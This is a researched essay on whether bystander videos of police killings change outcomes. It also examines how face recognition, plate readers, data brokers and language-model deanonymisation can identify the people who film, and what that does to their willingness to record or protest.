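No study appears to have isolated the effect of bystander video on whether an officer faces charges or goes to prison. Filmed killings differ from unfilmed ones in other ways that matter in court, such as the number of witnesses. Researchers are also more likely to hear about a video if it damages the police, because a bystander who films a justified shooting may never post the clip, and few people will remember it if she does.

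The nearest evidence comes from Chicago, where the police introduced body cameras district by district. Çubukçu, Sahin, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, compared complaints before and after the cameras arrived. With the cameras, investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and upheld more. This supports the idea that footage helps when a complaint would otherwise be one person's word against another's. But investigators could get this footage from the police, while a bystander's video reaches them only if the bystander comes forward.

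### Cameras in official hands

Punishing officers afterwards matters less if knowing they are being recorded already makes them behave better. Body cameras allow a direct test of this. In the largest trial, reported in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) worked with the police in Washington, DC, to assign cameras by lottery among 2,224 officers. The differences between officers with and without cameras in recorded uses of force, complaints from the public and other measures were small, and none was statistically significant.

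The more encouraging experiment in Rialto involved only 54 officers. Later research is closer to the Washington result. Lum, Koper, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on officers' use of force. Complaints tended to fall, though this may reflect a change in reporting rather than better treatment by officers.

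This result may not apply directly to bystander recording. Washington's officers worked in a city full of phones and security cameras, so those without a body camera may already have assumed that someone was filming them. Officers with and without cameras also often attended the same incidents, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Finally, the department kept the footage, and an officer who expects a supervisor to check a video only after a complaint has less to fear from it than from a stranger's video that may be on the news that evening.

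Control over the camera may matter too. Ariel, Sutherland, Henstock and colleagues (2016) reanalysed ten body-camera trials in *Report: increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras are driven by officer discretion*. Officers who followed the rule to keep the camera running throughout an encounter used force 37 per cent less often than officers without cameras, while those who chose when to switch it on used force 71 per cent more often. The trials did not assign officers to follow or ignore the rule, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an officer may well switch a camera on because a fight is starting. Still, the pattern is consistent with cameras restraining officers more when officers cannot turn them off, which is usually the case with a bystander's phone.

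### Opinion and institutions

Some of the largest protests in American history followed Frazier's video, and public opinion changed sharply, though much of the change did not last. The Pew Research Center found that 67 per cent of American adults supported the Black Lives Matter movement in June 2020, 55 per cent in September and 51 per cent in 2023. *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* (Reny and Newman, 2021) used a large weekly survey that began before Floyd's death. Approval of the police dropped quickly among liberals and people with little racial prejudice, but it hardly moved, or soon recovered, among conservatives and more prejudiced people. The study measured the effect of the protests, and nobody can say how large the protests would have been if people had only read about the killing.

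Some recordings led to new laws, sometimes years later. New York made it a felony for an officer to injure or kill someone with a chokehold and named the law after Garner, but only in June 2020, six years after his death and within weeks of Floyd's. The state also repealed a law that had kept officers' disciplinary records secret, including Pantaleo's. South Carolina acted faster. Two months after the release of Santana's video, which exposed a false police account, it passed a law to put body cameras on police across the state, subject to funding. The same law exempted the footage from public-records requests, which let police withhold it.

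In Minneapolis, a federal investigation that began after Chauvin's conviction found in 2023 that the police routinely used excessive force and had retaliated against people who observed and recorded them. The city agreed in January 2025 to reforms under a federal judge's supervision. That May the Justice Department, under a new administration, asked the judge to dismiss the case, and he did. The city remains under outside supervision through a separate agreement with the state's human rights department.

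Scrutiny can also do harm. In *Policing the Police*, Devi and Fryer (2020) studied what happened to crime after federal and state investigations of police departments. Crime fell slightly after most investigations. But in five cities where the investigation followed a notorious incident, including Baltimore and Chicago, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. Their preferred explanation is that officers there abruptly stopped doing much of their ordinary work. Not all of the five incidents were on video, and other things changed in those cities, so this is weak evidence against recording itself. It does suggest that public outrage can reduce the amount of work a police force does without improving the quality of that work.

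Police shot and killed just under 1,000 people nationwide in 2015 and more than 1,100 in 2023, according to the *Post*'s count. There is no sign in these counts that ten years of famous videos reduced the deaths, though the toll might have been higher without recordings.

### What happened to the people who recorded

Ramsey Orta's name was public within days of Garner's death. On August 2, 2014, the day after the medical examiner announced the homicide ruling, police arrested him on a gun charge. Further arrests followed, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to drug and weapon offences and received a four-year sentence. Court records document the arrests, plea and sentence. Orta alleges that police followed him, shone lights into his home and targeted him because of the video. He already had a record of arrests from before 2014. His guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not whether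 officers would have watched him so closely if he had never filmed Pantaleo.

Chris LeDay, an Air Force veteran in Georgia, may also have been arrested because he shared a video, but nobody has established that. In July 2016 he shared someone else's video of police killing Alton Sterling in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and helped it reach a large audience. About a day later, security staff detained him when he arrived for work at a military base, and he spent the night in jail. LeDay says they first told him that he matched the description of an assault suspect. The authorities eventually cited a warrant over unpaid traffic fines. The warrant was real, but the timing of the arrest is suspicious.

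Abdullah Muflahi, who filmed Sterling's killing outside the shop he owned, made a clearer complaint. He alleged in a lawsuit that officers locked him in a police car for hours and took the shop's security recordings without a warrant. If so, they acted against him on the spot, as officers had done for decades, and he knew whom to sue.

Darnella Frazier received a special citation from the Pulitzer Prize board in 2021. She has described panic attacks, reporters at the door and moving from hotel to hotel because her home no longer felt safe. There is no public evidence that officials retaliated against her. The harm she describes came from the event and from fame, so a rule against official retaliation would not have prevented it.

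None of these people became known through a face search. Frazier and LeDay posted under their own names, and Orta gave interviews. Feidin Santana had more control over when the public learned his name. After filming Scott's death, he was so afraid that he thought about deleting the video and leaving town. When he learned that the police account did not match what he had seen, he gave the recording to Scott's family instead. He identified himself publicly only after the state had charged Slager with murder.

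## How a face in a video becomes a name

Feidin Santana chose when the public would learn his name. A witness today may lose that choice as soon as an officer has a usable picture of her. If her face isn't enough to identify her, the officer may still be able to do so from her number plate, jacket, phone or old forum posts.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Suppose one of the officers who stopped the courier photographs Ana while she films. Software finds her face in the picture, crops it and straightens it so that her eyes are in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called a template or embedding.

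These numbers come from a training process and don't correspond to simple measurements such as the length of a nose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains the process. Engineers feed the network pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, to make the two templates more alike if the photographs show the same person and less alike if they show different people. The trained network produces similar templates for pictures of the same person in different light or at different ages, even if it was never trained on that person.

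The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these systems. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how the photographs in a gallery become templates too. The software compares Ana's template with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two templates, treated as arrows *a* and *b*:

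similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. NIST warns that the scores are not probabilities. Developers use different scales, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the match is right.

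The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared members of Congress with mugshots using Amazon's software, it got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, while the company recommended 99 per cent for police work. The ACLU answered that a default this inaccurate was itself dangerous.

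Unlocking a phone requires one-to-one verification, in which the software checks whether the face matches the owner's. Identification, or one-to-many search, starts without a claimed name, and the software has to reject everyone in a gallery of known faces except the right person. At an airport gate, such a system normally returns a name only if the similarity score passes a set threshold. Police have traditionally searched without a threshold, so their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low the scores, and a human examiner reviews them. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) quotes police guidelines that call this review "arguably the most important" step.

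The examiner's list will almost certainly include Ana's picture if she is in the gallery and the photograph is good. If she is not in the gallery, the list will be just as long, but every face on it will be someone else's. The examiner usually cannot tell in advance whether she is in the gallery. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta and Dhakal (2025) call this a central problem of one-to-many search.

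### Searching 200 million pictures

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. Call this rate *f* and the number of pictures in the gallery *N*. If the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who is not in the gallery produces *N* × *f* false candidates on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. US immigration agents search about 200 million images, which gives these results:

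| False match rate | Average number of false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 200 | Almost 100% |
| One in 100 million | 2 | 86% |
| One in a billion | 0.2 | 18% |

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but here it would bury an investigator in strangers.

The calculation leaves out that false match rates differ between groups of people, and that most false matches are between people of the same sex and similar origin. In an invented example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. Although the gallery has fewer women, a search for a woman who is not in it produces 0.2 false candidates on average, compared with 0.008 for a man.

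Some systems also avoid making millions of separate comparisons. They may adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery, or use an index to go straight to the most similar templates. NIST notes that false alarms in some of these systems hardly increase as the gallery grows, so the table may greatly overstate their errors. The 200 million images also show fewer than 200 million people, so a lookalike with five photographs in the gallery could appear five times in the results.

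The best systems now perform close to the bottom row of the table when the pictures are good. In results that the Federation of American Scientists summarise, the leading system searched 1.6 million mugshots and missed about one correct match in 2,000. At the same threshold, about one in 300 searches for people who were not in the gallery gave a false alarm. Dividing that false alarm rate by the size of the gallery implies a false match rate of about two in a billion. If that rate held for 200 million images, a search for an unlisted person would produce just under 0.4 false candidates on average. NIST also tests larger galleries. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that reports coming first in the mugshot tests, says the largest held 12 million identities.

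### Pictures from the street

Mugshots and visa photographs show a still face looking at the camera in decent light. The main collection in a 2019 NIST test was 26.6 million "reasonably well-controlled" portraits. Accuracy falls with even a modest drop in quality. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best mugshot system missed about one correct match in 30 on pictures from a kiosk, where people may not look straight at the camera, compared with one in 500 on mugshots.

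In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues tested much worse pictures, shrinking mugshots until the eyes were about five pixels apart, as they might be for a distant face in a video. With a match threshold set using good pictures, the software recognised fewer than 2 per cent of the people who were in the gallery, though it rarely matched anyone who was not. Lowering the threshold would find more people but also produce more false matches. The researchers cite earlier tests in which leading systems gave false alarms in more than 20 per cent of searches with poor pictures.

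However, even a blurry picture can sometimes identify someone. The same researchers ran ten separately trained networks and accepted a name only if all ten ranked the same person first. At the lowest resolution, this method missed more than half of the people in the gallery. But when the networks agreed on someone who was in the gallery, they were right at least 97 per cent of the time. The galleries held fewer than 13,000 people, so the method might do worse on a national one.

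An agent who walks up to Ana and holds a phone in front of her face avoids most of these problems. The agent's picture will probably be closer in quality to a kiosk photograph than to a still from a security camera. Test results for grainy surveillance images may therefore make this kind of search look less accurate than it is.

### Mobile Fortify and Clearview AI

Mobile Fortify, the phone app that immigration agents use, returns a person's name, date of birth, nationality, immigration number and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which is based on the app's user manuals. The app draws on records from DHS, the State Department and state law enforcement. In a leaked email quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to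 identify people*, ICE told its deportation staff to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, and the quoted sentence sets no other condition.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) summarises the complaint in a lawsuit by two observers in Maine. They allege that agents began using the app in May 2025 and that DHS keeps every photograph, along with the place where the agent took it, for 15 years. The judge accepted these allegations as true only to decide an emergency request, which he refused, so his order does not prove them.

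An internal DHS privacy analysis does support the point about storage. It allows the department to keep faces, fingerprints and locations for up to 15 years even if the search finds no match, according to *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, in the trade publication Biometric Update. The publication's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes similar terms for a version meant for local police. So even if Ana is not in the gallery, searching for her may leave a government record of her face and where she was standing. In November 2025, a coalition complained in a letter published by EPIC, a privacy organisation, that ICE had not carried out a full privacy assessment specifically for the app.

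The government told the Maine court that ICE had searched its databases and found that nobody had entered either observer's information. This may be consistent with the storage rule, because the agents the observers saw pointing phones at them could have been filming without running a search.

Clearview AI, a private company, built its gallery from pictures on the internet. The Maine complaint describes billions of images taken from social media, YouTube and millions of other sites, and alleges that ICE has used the service in operations outside Maine. Clearview now claims more than 70 billion images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. People who have never given a photograph to a government or posted one online can still be in the gallery if a friend posted a holiday picture that shows them. A match can lead to the page where the picture appeared, which may name the person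 or show who their friends are.

DHS said in 2024 that it used Clearview to investigate child exploitation. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* reports that a $3.75 million contract later extended this use to investigating attacks on law enforcement. Current and former officials told reporters that agents in Minneapolis were using both Clearview and Mobile Fortify, while Clearview said its work for DHS focused on child exploitation and cybercrime. Clearview and NEC, which supplies Mobile Fortify's face recognition, have both submitted algorithms to NIST, but those tests do not cover photos agents take on the street, so it is hard to judge how accurate either system is there.

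### Number plates, clothes and phones

A number plate is easier to search than a face. It is a short string of characters, and if the camera reads it correctly, it matches one entry in the registry. But that entry names the car's owner, who may not be the driver, as the call to Xenia Pantos's spouse showed.

The Maine complaint says ICE began using a plate-scanning app called Mobile Companion in November 2025. According to the complaint, the app shows where cameras have previously recorded a car, its usual travel patterns, and information from commercial data brokers, including the owner's addresses, phone numbers, associates and social media activity. Agents can allegedly put a plate on a watchlist and get an alert whenever a camera in a national network detects it. A government declaration in the case acknowledges that DHS uses plate readers and facial recognition, but the other details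 come from the observers alone.

Someone who hides her face and arrives on foot may still be recognisable by her clothes, her build or a distinctive bag. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) describes software that can search large amounts of video for a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case. Older programs recognised only the kinds of object that engineers had trained them to find. Newer models that combine images and language can search for almost anything a user describes in ordinary words. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, estimated in March 2025 that analysing video with such a model cost about 10 cents an hour. An investigator could use one to follow a masked person from camera to camera until that person uncovers her face or gets into a car. But a research firm that tested one security product found some results "incredibly impressive"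 and others "incredibly bad".

Many phone apps also record where people have been, and brokers sell that data. A list of phones near a protest may not contain names, but a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to connect to a household. Biometric Update found that DHS had spent nearly $10 million on tools to monitor social media, gather data from brokers and in some cases access a phone's contents or location. ICE has also asked companies what it could learn about people and their devices from advertising technology.

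### Linking an anonymous account to a person

If Ana posts her video under a pseudonym, her other posts may reveal who she is. She might mention her job, a local school or an unusual hobby, and each detail reduces the number of people she could be. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of identification with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

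Researchers gave an AI agent internet access and asked it to identify users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and people who had taken part in interviews run by the AI company Anthropic. The agent worked only from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. It identified people "at high precision", doing work that would take a human investigator hours. The researchers also built a system that matches people across two large collections of text. A language model picks out details that could identify each writer, and the system turns them into embeddings and finds the closest candidates, much as a face search does. A model then compares the best candidates more carefully and rejects weak matches.

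The researchers could check their answers only for accounts whose owners they could establish, and those owners may be less careful than someone hiding from the police. In one test, they split one Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part and tried to match the two. That user had no reason to write differently in the later part. A cautious observer who reveals little and keeps her accounts separate would probably be harder to find, but she would have to stay cautious in every post.

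### Putting the traces together

Clues that are weak on their own can identify someone when an investigator combines them. Suppose a face search returns Ana and 200 strangers. If the strangers are spread evenly across the country's population, about two of them live in a metropolitan area with 1 per cent of that population. A plate reader near the pharmacy might then pick out Ana's car. Biometric Update describes federal agents combining evidence this way, using social media posts, commercial data and earlier encounters to strengthen a partial face match. Officials said agents were also using a database, built by the software company Palantir, that merges government and commercial records to help locate people.

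There seem to be no good figures for how many staff hours such a profile took before automation, but the scale is easy to estimate. One person looking at 200 million photographs for one second each would need about 28 years of full-time work. Watching an hour of video at normal speed takes a person an hour, compared with Stanley's figure of 10 cents.

In an arson case from the protests over George Floyd's death, investigators identified a masked woman largely by hand. She had set fire to police cars outside Philadelphia's City Hall on May 30, 2020. According to an FBI affidavit, agents started with news footage from a helicopter. They then found pictures on Instagram and from an amateur photographer that showed her forearm tattoo and the slogan on her T-shirt. An online shop sold the shirt, and a customer in Philadelphia had reviewed it. Agents followed the customer's username to other websites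 until they had a name and a workplace. The workplace's website had a video showing the same tattoo. The woman later pleaded guilty.

The people who took those pictures had no say in how the FBI used them. The agents had a serious crime to solve, which justified the hours they spent. They would have been much less likely to spend that time on a woman who had filmed an arrest. Faster searches weaken this practical limit, even if the law stays the same.

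### Footage that exposes the people in it

In Minneapolis, the FBI took still images from publicly posted protest videos and ran them through face recognition. The identification appeared in a federal criminal complaint over alleged property damage, Biometric Update reports. The FBI can search hundreds of millions of images, including mugshots and photos from driving licences and visa applications.

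Video is especially useful for identifying someone because an investigator needs only one good frame. At 30 frames a second, Ana's ninety-second recording contains 2,700 frames, though the courier's friend may turn away or move out of focus in most of them. Deleting the post won't remove any copies that others have already saved. Later software may also be able to identify a face that is too blurred for today's.

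Published footage can add faces to a gallery as well as provide faces to search for. If a company such as Clearview copies Ana's video, a future search for an onlooker could return a frame from it. Even without a name, the frame would show where that onlooker was and who stood nearby.

### When the name is wrong

As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition. Most of the people arrested were black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over an assault after a search using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Nine is few compared with the number of police searches, but the count includes only mistakes that somebody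 discovered and made public.

The risk of a false match is much higher for some groups. In NIST tests that the Federation describes, the leading system in March 2025 wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Figures for such small groups are uncertain, and the chief scientist of one face recognition company says that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. NIST found large differences even with high-quality pictures, so better cameras would not remove the problem.

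Human checks catch some mistakes but can also make them more convincing. Michigan police searched 49 million photographs in a theft case, and an examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates, Robert Williams, who was innocent. A larger photo gallery makes this kind of error more likely because it usually contains a closer lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on witnesses by having 104 students study pictures of a man and then look for him in a set of six photographs. In some sets, the researchers replaced the man with the most similar stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

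Students picked the stranger about 8 per cent of the time with the smallest gallery, 9 per cent with the middle one and 20 per cent with the largest. The experiment used only eight target faces, all of black men, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the photo collection, which may have affected the result. Still, it suggests that a witness's choice of the software's candidate is weak confirmation, because the software selected that person for looking like the suspect. Indiana now requires police to have other evidence before they put someone who was identified by face recognition into a lineup.

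Combining data can hide a mistake in a similar way. If Ana is not in the gallery, one of the two local strangers in the earlier example may look like a good match, especially if that stranger often shops at the same pharmacy. In a criminal trial, the stranger's lawyer could challenge the identification. But if an agency quietly puts her on a list or takes away a travel privilege, she may never learn that a face search was involved, and she has no reason to connect the penalty with a video she did not make.

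## Whether identification deters people from recording and protesting

When Ana sees an officer hit the courier, she does not know how accurate a face search is or whether the officers will run one, so she has to guess what might happen to her if she films. It is hard to measure how often such guesses stop people from filming. Researchers have mostly studied whether people protest, read or voice opinions under surveillance, and those studies offer only indirect evidence about filming.

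### What a person weighs

Economists usually model deterrence as a comparison between what an act is worth to someone and what it may cost. Applied to filming, a person records if

*v* > *p* × *L*

Here *v* is the value she places on recording, *p* is her estimate of the chance that officials will identify and punish her for it, and *L* is what she would lose if they did. Suppose Ana would accept $50 worth of trouble to film the courier, and that a visit from agents, a lawyer's bill and a lost travel privilege would together cost her $5,000. She would film only if she thought the chance of being identified and punished was below 1 per cent.

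Officials have to identify Ana before they can punish her, so *p* is the chance that they identify her multiplied by the chance that they then punish her. Suppose they can identify one stranger in 50 and they punish one in ten of those they identify. Ana's expected loss is $10, and she films. If face search lets them identify one stranger in two, her expected loss rises to $250 and she doesn't film, even though officials are no more likely to punish the people they identify.

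People differ in how much they value a recording (*v*) and how much they could lose by making it (*L*). A committed observer may value a recording at far more than $50, while someone with a pending immigration case could lose far more than $5,000. So fear changes who films as well as how many people do. Those who keep filming will tend to have strong convictions or little to lose, which makes it easier for officials to dismiss their videos as the work of activists.

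Punishing a few people can deter many because people act on their own estimate of the risk. If 10,000 people in a city filmed officers last year and officials punished 20 of them, the true risk was one in 500, but someone who read about several of the 20 may guess one in 20. The true risk also rises as people stop filming. If only 1,000 still film and officials again punish 20, it becomes one in 50, which may drive out more people. The risk falls when many people film at once and officers lack the time to pursue them all. Automated identification weakens this safety in numbers because listing 10,000 names takes little more work than listing 20.

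People who believe that officials keep a database of those who film may be deterred even if no database exists. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of such a list has half the expected loss she would have if she were certain. A denial helps only if she believes it. She also learns little from experience, because a penalty may come late or without explanation, and a year without a penalty does not prove that she is not on a list. Many people also dislike unknown odds more than known ones, so a vague threat may deter them more than a precise one of the same average size.

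Jon Penney goes beyond this calculation in his book *Chilling Effects: Repression, Conformity, and Power in the Digital Age*. According to *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, he argues that people who feel watched also become more conformist and compliant. An officer who addresses Ana by name might make filming feel like misbehaviour, whatever penalty she expects. If Penney is right, anonymity would remove only part of the pressure on a witness, whereas in the simple model a witness whom nobody can identify has nothing to fear.

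The same essay quotes Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." People who film the police hope for the same effect on officers, yet body cameras hardly changed what officers did in the Washington trial. One explanation is that officers rarely face punishment for using force, so they can expect to lose little even when a camera shows who did it. By the same reasoning, identification deters people most when they have reason to expect consequences, and a face search with no penalty behind it might not worry Ana much for long.

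### A crowd and a side street

Fear matters less in a crowd because one person's recording may be enough. The table shows the chance of at least one recording if bystanders decide independently and fear cuts each one's probability of filming from 0.10 to 0.02.

| Bystanders | Chance of a recording at 0.10 | Chance of a recording at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
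| 100 | Almost 100% | 87% |

When few people film in the first place, fear reduces recordings by about four-fifths for both a lone bystander and a group of three. The loss is a little over three-fifths for a group of 20 and about an eighth for a group of 100, so even 20 people are too few to offset much of the effect of fear.

Deterrence reduces the chance of getting several recordings more than the chance of getting one. With 20 bystanders, the chance that at least two film falls from 61 per cent to 6 per cent. In the Pretti case, several angles together showed what no single clip could, so losing a second video can matter even if one survives.

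A fear that everyone shares makes it less likely that someone in a crowd will record, even if each person's average chance of filming stays the same. Suppose that on half of all evenings a story about retaliation has frightened everyone and nobody films, while on the other evenings each person films with probability 0.20. Each person's average probability of filming is still 0.10, but the chance that at least one person in a crowd of 20 records is 49 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if people decided independently every evening.

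People also react to what they expect others to do. Before a march in Hong Kong in 2016, the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who had underestimated the number became less likely to go, perhaps because they thought they weren't needed. A bystander who sees other people already recording may think the same, though their presence may also encourage her to record.

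A lone observer is also easier to identify. If only three people were on the street, officers can often work out from the camera angle who made the video, even without a face search. Her absence also matters most. Someone who films nine times out of ten provides the same chance of a recording as about 22 independent bystanders who each film one time in ten. So officials who wanted fewer recordings would gain more by frightening a few regular observers, some of whom did stop in 2026, than by worrying many passers-by.

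### Moscow's metro

Moscow has gone further than most cities in using face recognition against protesters. It had more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition by September 2017 and about 175,000 three years later, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

On August 23, 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. A police anti-extremism unit found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The images did not include his name, but within two days the police had his name and home address. They arrested him at a metro station on August 30. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for holding a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure, without notifying the authorities.

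Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use and their report mentioned only "operational-search activities". The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because nothing else explained how they had found him so fast, and the government had not denied it. In July 2023 the court held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It added that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect". This was a legal judgment about a likely harm, and the court had no figures on how many people had stayed at home. The person who posted the video probably sympathised with Glukhin, but the video gave the police an image of his face to search for.

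By 2021 police were also stopping people before they could protest. Reuters' *Face control* (2021) reports that officers detained Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, in the metro on his way to a rally that January and told him a "Face-ID" camera system had identified him. The practice spread after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, counted at least 141 people whom police detained as a precaution that year, many on public holidays when the authorities expected protests.

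For *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. Police held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. At least 12 signed a document promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning against it. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) call this kind of intimidation "anticipatory repression" in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. One of the six AI systems they examine is Sfera, which officers named to many of the 29.

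The 141 detentions were few for a city of about 13 million people. That is consistent with the idea that punishing a few people can frighten many, but it doesn't show that the detentions had this effect. Russia also made it a crime to discredit its armed forces or spread false information about them, with prison sentences of up to 15 years, so protest would probably have declined even without cameras.

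Police can also keep someone from a protest by stopping him on the way, whether or not this frightens him. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, held up an anti-war poster alone in central Moscow in May 2022. A little over a week later police detained him twice in one day, and an official advised him to stay away from demonstrations because he had a young child. In June he handed out anti-war badges. Police detained him again that month, in August and in September. The warnings did not deter him at first, but police could still take him off the street.

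OVD-Info found that police had taken suspected protesters from workplaces and university classes, sometimes more than six months after a protest, and that the time limit for bringing the most common charge had risen to a year. Delayed arrests may deter people more than arrests on the spot, because anyone who attended has to spend months wondering whether the police will come. Reuters found that about 90 per cent of 153 appeals had failed in cases that relied on surveillance evidence.

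The technology has spread well beyond the capital. In October 2023, the chief executive of NtechLab, a Russian vendor, said its system was working in 60 regions, up from five in 2021, according to VSquare. Because the spread has been uneven, researchers could compare protests in places with and without the technology. A group of economists did roughly this in China.

### Police purchases and unrest in China

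Police tend to buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so a plain comparison of cities could make it look as if the technology caused unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, got around part of this problem by using the weather. Their data covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, along with government contracts for face recognition. A computer method picked out the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere that made unrest in a given prefecture more likely. The economists then asked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more of the technology. In simplified form, their equation was

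unrest = *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × weather + *b*₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors

"AI" is the stock of face recognition that the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is how far current conditions favoured unrest. If the technology suppresses unrest, *b*₃ should be negative, and it was. In a prefecture whose stock was one standard deviation larger, the effect of weather that favoured unrest fell by about a quarter. Where police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, it fell by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that being filmed was not enough without identification.

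Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect, so the result is less likely to simply reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers afterwards and shifted towards desk jobs, so they seem to have changed how they worked.

However, the result is less firm than the headline figure suggests. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the effect passed only a lenient statistical test. Although the weather was outside anyone's control, police chose their purchases and may have bought more where they foresaw trouble. That could explain why, in average weather, the estimates imply more unrest where police had bought large stocks of both cameras and face recognition. The finding therefore concerns how sharply unrest rises when conditions favour it, and does not show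 that face recognition makes a place calmer overall.

Fear is also only one possible explanation, because police with face recognition could have arrested organisers early or followed them between protests, much as Moscow's police did with Chernyshov. The study measured unrest reported in the news, so it cannot show whether fewer bystanders filmed the police. The same amount of fear could affect protests and recording very differently, because a protest usually needs many participants and a recording needs only one.

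*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) cites early evidence that fewer people protest where public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. This closely resembles the Chinese finding and probably should not count as independent confirmation of it. Tokson mainly argues about what might happen in the United States, where courts, elections and a freer press could either reduce people's fear or give them more ways to act on their anger.

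### Reading, posting and organising

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed the agency's online surveillance. Researchers could then compare people's behaviour before and after they learned of the monitoring. Penney, in a 2016 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, looked at how often people opened 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He chose them from a list of terms that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data covered 32 months and 81 million page views.

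Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them at the time of the revelations. Views dropped immediately by more than 30 per cent. November 2012 and July 2014 were extreme outliers because wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without the Hamas data, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent.

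Penney found signs of a lasting effect only when he excluded that article. Without it, monthly views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000, but when it was included, the later trend did not change significantly. The decline could mean a lasting chill, but The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the data included only visits from desktop computers, which phones were gradually replacing. Penney did compare the articles with other Wikipedia traffic, which makes the shift to phones a less likely explanation for the sudden drop than for the slow decline.

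Some of the drop may also have come from news about the NSA displacing interest in terrorism, rather than from fear. An earlier study of Google searches, which Penney used as a model, found a fall of only 5 per cent for sensitive terms. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain even for reading, where researchers have an almost complete count of what people did, and nobody has a similar count of how many people see an arrest and decide whether to film it.

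Reading about dirty bombs is also a different kind of choice from filming an arrest. Most readers are just curious, so their *v* is small and a slight risk may deter them. A passer-by with a mild interest may resemble them, but a trained observer who has driven across town to film probably does not.

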